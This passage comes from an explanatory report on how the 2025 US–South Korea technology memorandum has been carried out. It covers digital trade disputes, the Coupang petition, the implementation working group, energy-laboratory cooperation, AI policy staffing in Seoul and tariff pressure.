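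A Korean agency that wants to use a commercial cloud service must choose one with a government security certificate. ITIF's *South Korea’s Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) objects that the certification rules require local data processing and Korean encryption standards. For moderately sensitive work, the rules also favour physically separate equipment, whereas American companies usually separate customers by software. A provider that serves many countries from shared data centres would have to build a separate system for South Korea. The Korean government can answer that it wants government data under its own control, but ITIF argues that physical separation is required even where it has no technical benefit. The US International Trade Administration counts cloud platforms among American companies' best opportunities in the Korean AI market, so the rules affect a business that the US government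 wants to expand.

Seoul accepted more specific language two weeks after the signing, in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). The two governments commit there to ensure that American companies do not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services. The fact sheet names two subjects:

- Network usage fees are payments that Korean internet providers want from companies such as Netflix and Google, whose videos account for much of their traffic.
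- Online platform regulations are rules on how dominant app stores, marketplaces and search engines treat competitors and sellers.

The governments also commit to easing cross-border transfers of location, reinsurance and personal data. The mention of location data refers to a long dispute over Google's request to process detailed Korean maps abroad, which Seoul had refused on security grounds.

South Korea can still regulate platforms through a law that treats Korean and American companies alike, although the two governments may disagree about what "alike" means. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large American technology companies, objected to one Korean bill because its size thresholds would cover mostly American platforms and exempt most Korean ones. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in Asia the Pacific* reports that the Korean government suspended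 that bill indefinitely after talks with US officials. The report came out in October 2025, so American pressure had already stopped one bill before the fact sheet existed. A second bill would apply to platforms with more than 100 billion won in brokerage fees or 1 trillion won in domestic sales, and would set standard contracts and short deadlines for paying sellers.

### The Coupang petition

The fact sheet soon became evidence in a trade dispute. Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer, but its parent company is American and its shares trade in New York. In November 2025, it disclosed a leak of personal data from 33.7 million customer accounts, equal to more than half the country's population. Several Korean authorities began investigating.

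In January 2026, two American investors in Coupang, Greenoaks and Altimeter, petitioned the US Trade Representative to investigate South Korea. They argued that Korean officials were using the leak to attack an American company for the benefit of its competitors, and they attached the joint fact sheet as an exhibit. The petition relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs on a country whose unreasonable or discriminatory practices burden American commerce. The investors therefore did not need to show that Seoul had broken a binding agreement. The fact sheet still helps them because it records South Korea's promise not to discriminate against American companies in digital regulation.

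Seoul says it is enforcing its laws as it would against any company, and it has a good precedent. In August 2025, the Korean privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, a Korean company, a record 134.8 billion won over a leak that affected about 23 million people. The investors would have to show that the authorities treated Coupang more harshly than its larger leak justified.

The Trade Representative normally has 45 days after such a petition to decide whether to open an investigation. The outcome of this petition is unclear, as is any effect on how Korean regulators treat Coupang. The memorandum would have been weaker support for the petition, because none of its passages on AI promises American companies equal treatment.

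## Carrying out the memorandum since October 2025

On the day of the signing, Seoul said Ha and Kratsios would hold talks after the ceremony to settle specific measures for turning the memorandum into projects. The Korea–US Joint Committee on Science and Technology would meet in Washington in 2026 and help carry them out, according to Bloomingbit's *Korea-U.S. governments sign new agreement after 10 years*. No result of any such talks between Ha and Kratsios is known.

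The Joint Committee predates the memorandum. The heads of OSTP and the Science Ministry co-chaired its 11th meeting in Seoul in May 2023, according to the White House's *Readout of U.S.-ROK Joint Committee Meeting* (2023), so a 12th was likely at some point even without a new deal. A search of Korean and English news coverage up to early December 2026 found no report that it has taken place. Officials may have met with little publicity, or the meeting could still happen in the last few weeks of the year. But Seoul planned to present the memorandum's first results there, so it would have had good reason to publicise the meeting.

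### The implementation working group

Bae, the science minister, took the next visible step on 19 February 2026, when he met Kratsios during the AI summit in New Delhi. They agreed to launch a working group to carry out the memorandum. Asia Business Daily listed its subjects as AI, research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic science, which are nearly all the subjects in the memorandum. The group was to include government officials and outside experts, with a subcommittee for each field. The Science Ministry coordinates the work in Seoul, and the State Department coordinates it in Washington, though it abolished its science cooperation office in 2025.

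The group held its first official session on 9 April, more than five months after the signing. Digital Today reported that the Science Ministry and the foreign ministry attended for South Korea, and OSTP and the State Department for the United States. The two sides agreed on how to organise the group and discussed its goals. The subcommittees would then look for concrete projects, and the ministry hoped to present the outcome at the Joint Committee later in the year, according to MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal* (2026).

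No later session appears in known news coverage, and neither government is known to have published a list of projects. The only known output after a year is an organisational plan. The last public sign of activity came in August 2026, when Koo Hyuk-chae, South Korea's first vice minister of science, discussed the group's progress in Washington with Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. The subcommittees may have been meeting without publicity, as such bodies often do.

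South Korea and the United States had already launched an AI working group in April 2024 to cooperate on AI development, research, international standards and compatible policies, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Korean side consisted of the same two ministries that attended the first session in 2026. The new group covers many more fields, but its AI subcommittee has much the same job as the earlier group. It is unclear what the earlier group achieved or whether the new one replaced it.

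### The Department of Energy and the laboratories

On the same trip to Washington, Koo signed a statement of interest covering nuclear and high-energy physics with Dario Gil, the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science. The two sides will look for ways to cooperate on large research facilities and computational science. They will also set up a joint quantum committee to carry out the agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree to expand cooperation in nuclear, high-energy physics*.

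The statement of intent is the strongest candidate for a practical result of the memorandum, whose second part includes both quantum technology and basic science. But The Korea Times reported the signing and Koo's talk with Klein as separate events and did not describe the statement as a product of the working group. The plan also predates the memorandum. In September 2025, five weeks before the Gyeongju ceremony, Bae visited the department's Brookhaven National Laboratory, and his ministry said it was already seeking a statement of intent with the department (The Asia Business Daily, *Korea and U.S. Strengthen Quantum Technology Alliance*). The plan therefore did not come from the memorandum, though the memorandum may have helped win the department's agreement.

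The statement also matters politically because it suggests that the department is planning closer work with Korean scientists despite listing South Korea as a "sensitive" country. The statement does not end that listing.

Japan has achieved more with the U.S. Department of Energy than South Korea has. In June 2026 the United States and Japan announced a plan to spend $1 billion over five years on joint research, with each country paying half if their legislatures approve the money. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as quantum information, fusion and laboratories that run experiments with AI and robots. The department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) states that the collaboration builds on Japan's Technology Prosperity Deal. No comparable statement is known for South Korea.

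Japan's deal is a useful comparison because it is also non-binding and unfunded. Japan signed a statement of intent with the department in January 2026 and had a budget plan and named institutions five months later. South Korea signed its statement of interest only in August. If it moved at the same speed, a funded programme might appear in early 2027, but no funding amount has been reported so far.

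Other laboratory work grew out of cooperation that predates the memorandum. In March 2026, the Korea Institute of Energy Research held workshops with two of the department's national laboratories and chose joint projects on AI and energy. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact*, traced this cooperation to the August 2023 Camp David summit of the American, Japanese and South Korean leaders. The Korean institute had signed its agreement with one of the laboratories in January 2025, nine months before the memorandum.

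In October 2026 South Korea hosted the sixth meeting of a separate international forum on quantum technology, the 13-country Quantum Development Group. An OSTP official helped lead the American delegation, and the State Department highlighted joint research, secure supply chains and international standards, according to The Korea Times' *US highlights quantum technology cooperation with S. Korea, other partners* (2026). All three fit the memorandum's quantum plans, so a future agreement on quantum standards could come from this group, the Department of Energy's committee or the working group.

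### The San Francisco deals and the foreign ministry's talks

Companies have announced far larger plans than the governments have. On 24 July 2026, President Lee met the heads of Korean and American technology companies in San Francisco. Kim Yong-beom, his chief of staff for policy, said the companies had agreed on projects worth $950 billion, as reported in The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026).

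Most of that money is for Korean chips. SK Group signed long-term agreements to supply $750 billion worth over five years, including more than $500 billion through its partnership with Nvidia, according to Yi (2026) in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*. Samsung and the American chip designer Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding on a $200 billion partnership through 2030. Those two figures add up to the $950 billion. Naver's $10 billion plan to build AI data centres around the world with Nvidia and Brookfield, a Canadian investor, would bring the sum to $960 billion, so the official total was probably rounded or did not include it. The total also mixes supply agreements with looser promises, so it is a poor guide to what the companies will spend.

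Neither The Korea Times nor Yi credited the memorandum with any of these deals. The chip sales have a simpler explanation, since Nvidia needs high-bandwidth memory for its processors and SK Hynix is the leading supplier. Naver's plan is closer to the memorandum's idea of joint AI exports, because a Korean company would run American processors in other countries. But no public evidence connects the plan with the working group or American export support.

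In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to business leaders at the same event, President Lee (2026) promised that South Korea would be a dependable base for making AI chips, adopt AI faster than other countries, help expand the AI market worldwide, and spread the benefits widely among its own people. The speech is separate from the declaration that ten governments issued in the same city in November, and it doesn't mention the memorandum. Much of it would fit the memorandum's aims, but President Lee presented the plans as South Korea's own and invited companies from all over the world to join them.

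The foreign ministry's talks with Washington have focused on investment. On 16 November 2026, the day after the ten governments issued their declaration, Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina met Jacob Helberg of the State Department in San Francisco. According to the Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026), Kim asked for American support for Korean investment projects and for reliable entry for the business people and technicians who would work on them. She also explained the AI Basic Act and described plans to match Korean and American companies on chips, data centres and physical AI (AI in robots and other machines).

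Helberg encouraged joint business projects, and both sides agreed to work more closely on AI. They expect to continue talks at the 11th Senior Economic Dialogue, a regular meeting between the foreign ministry and the State Department that had no date yet, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Seeks U.S. Support for Investment as AI Ties Deepen* (2026). The article does not mention the memorandum or the working group, although the State Department coordinates the group for the United States. The ministry and the department appear to be discussing AI business in a separate forum.

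### Who is responsible in Seoul

The Science Ministry has been the Korean agency publicly involved in every known step since the signing. Digital Today did not list the AI Future Planning office, which had helped negotiate the memorandum, among the bodies at the April session.

The ministry had taken over the visible work by February, while Ha was still in office, so his departure does not explain the shift. President Lee accepted Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026, a day after Ha said he wanted to leave, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Accepts Resignations of Jung Woo Ha and Eunsoo Jeon* (2026). Ha left to run for the ruling Democratic Party in a parliamentary by-election in Busan on 3 June, which he lost.

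A better explanation is the usual division of labour. Digital Today's *Vacant presidential office AI post raises questions* describes the office as making plans and the ministry as carrying them out. Under that division, a working group with subcommittees on subjects ranging from satellites to drug supply chains belongs with the ministry. No one announced that responsibility for the memorandum had moved, and the office may still give instructions that outsiders don't see.

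Ha's departure left a gap at the top of AI policy. An editorial in The Korea Times said the departure raised questions about continuity and the government's credibility. An official in the cloud industry told Digital Today that the decision was bewildering when the national AI ecosystem was only beginning to form. Others thought Ha might do more for AI policy in the National Assembly, where he could work on the necessary laws.

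Lim Moon-young, the full-time vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, had also left to run in a by-election. Bae filled that post while running his ministry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*. This made him the government's most important AI official for about four months. The San Francisco deals and the statement with the Department of Energy date from this period, so the government could evidently conclude large agreements without a senior secretary for AI.

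President Lee filled both posts on 30 August 2026. Ha became the council's full-time vice chair, and Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, became senior secretary for AI and future planning. A third appointee got a new post overseeing the government's "megaprojects" in chips, data centres and physical AI, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026).

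Lee Hae-min had worked at Google and been chief product officer of a Korean survey company. The appointment also had a political side. Kim (2026), in *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief*, reported that observers saw it as an attempt to unite the progressive camp, where supporters were quarrelling over a possible merger of the two parties. (Cheong Wa Dae is the presidential office.)

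The new arrangement makes it harder for a foreign government to know whom to contact. Lee Hae-min promised to be a "control tower" for national AI strategy. A day later, Ha said his council would be the "central axis of national AI governance" and would settle disputes between ministries, according to Money Today's *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee* (2026). Both descriptions overlap with the AI Future Planning office's intended role when Ha led it.

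Neither official is known to have claimed responsibility for the memorandum. Money Today listed the priorities in Ha's first speech as vice chair as the megaprojects, wider use of AI and AI education for all citizens. Ha still deals with American companies. Apple, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm were among those at his November meeting with the American Chamber of Commerce, Lee reported in The Korea Times.

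### The British suspension and the tariff threats

Either country can let a non-binding deal lapse when relations worsen, as Britain was the first to learn. In December 2025, the press reported that the United States had suspended its deal with Britain, three months after signing it. American officials were dissatisfied with the wider trade talks, where they wanted Britain to change its digital services tax and food standards. The deal's start depended on progress in trade, which made the suspension easy for Washington to justify. It is unclear whether the two countries have fully resumed work and, if so, on what terms.

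The Korean memorandum took effect at signing and has no known similar condition. This offers only modest protection, because the United States can stop attending meetings without invoking a clause. The British case also shows that Washington may use technology cooperation as leverage in disputes over other issues. Washington still continued the series, signing the deal with Sweden five months later.

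On 26 January 2026, Trump threatened South Korea with 25% tariffs, complaining that the National Assembly had not approved a separate agreement, South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. Of that, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion is for other strategic sectors, according to the joint fact sheet published by the US Trade Representative's office. Those sectors include AI and quantum computing.

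Trump's complaint was about investment, and there is no evidence that the threat affected the technology memorandum. The timing suggests it didn't, since Bae and Kratsios agreed on the working group less than four weeks later, when the National Assembly still hadn't passed the investment bill.

The investment agreement is also a non-binding memorandum, but it has much stronger incentives. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) explains how it works:

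1. A committee under the US commerce secretary consults a Korean-led committee and recommends projects, and the US president chooses among them.
2. South Korea has 45 days to provide the money for a chosen project, with total payments capped at $20 billion a year.
3. The two governments share the project's cash flow equally until it has covered an agreed amount based on the investment and interest. After that, the United States gets 90%.
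4. South Korea may refuse a project, but the US president can then raise tariffs, and South Korea temporarily loses its share of the cash flow.

If Washington chose a data centre that Seoul thought would lose money, Seoul would have to weigh the likely loss against the cost of tariffs on its cars. The institute argues that this arrangement encourages the United States to choose riskier projects, because South Korea bears much of the loss if they fail. It also sees advantages for South Korea, which might avoid higher tariffs and whose managers and suppliers would be preferred where possible. The institute is a registered US agent for a South Korean public research body, which may affect its assessment of a deal that Seoul disliked.

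After this pressure, the National Assembly passed the necessary law in March 2026, and by August ministers were negotiating the first project, with energy as the main subject, according to The Korea Times' *Industry minister says 'meaningful progress' achieved in talks with US* (2026). Seoul announced investment projects in October. The threat was probably not the only cause, since the ruling party already supported the investment and the parties were mainly arguing about whether the agreement needed ratification. But no politician in either country is known to have put comparable pressure on the technology working group.

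Senior diplomats also spent more time on the investment deal. In September the new US ambassador, Michelle Steel, met Kim Jina to discuss carrying out the joint fact sheet (The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026)). Four days later, the two countries' top diplomats promised to work for good results from the investment talks (The Korea Times' *Cho, Rubio agree to work together for 'good' results from talks* (2026)).

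### What analysts expect

Analysts have written much more about the US–Korean technology relationship than about the memorandum itself. Sung-han Kim (2026) argues in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the AI race now depends more on turning AI into national power than on inventing better models. He considers South Korea a pivotal partner because its chips, factories and digital infrastructure can bring American inventions into everyday use.

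If Kim is right, both governments have reasons to cooperate that would outlast a change of president in either country. But companies have the same reasons and can act on them without a memorandum. The Korea Economic Institute noticed this pattern in the investment deal, where cooperation in the strategic industries was advancing before the fund existed. One example was a $7.4 billion project involving Korea Zinc to smelt critical minerals in Tennessee.

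The memorandum is more likely to make a difference where companies can't act alone, as in research security, shared tests and access to public laboratories. Donovan, the former OSTP official, had told McKenzie to expect to wait years. By that standard, one known meeting in the first year is slow but not yet a failure. Japan's billion-dollar programme, however, shows that a government can move faster under a similar deal.

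Future tariffs are a more serious worry. The Korea Economic Institute warned that the investment agreement may not stop Washington from using new tariffs as leverage over other issues, including digital trade. The White House has already linked the technology memorandum to its complaints about Korean rules for platforms and data hosting. A dispute over those rules could therefore threaten the working group even if its members were working well together, as the trade talks threatened the British deal.
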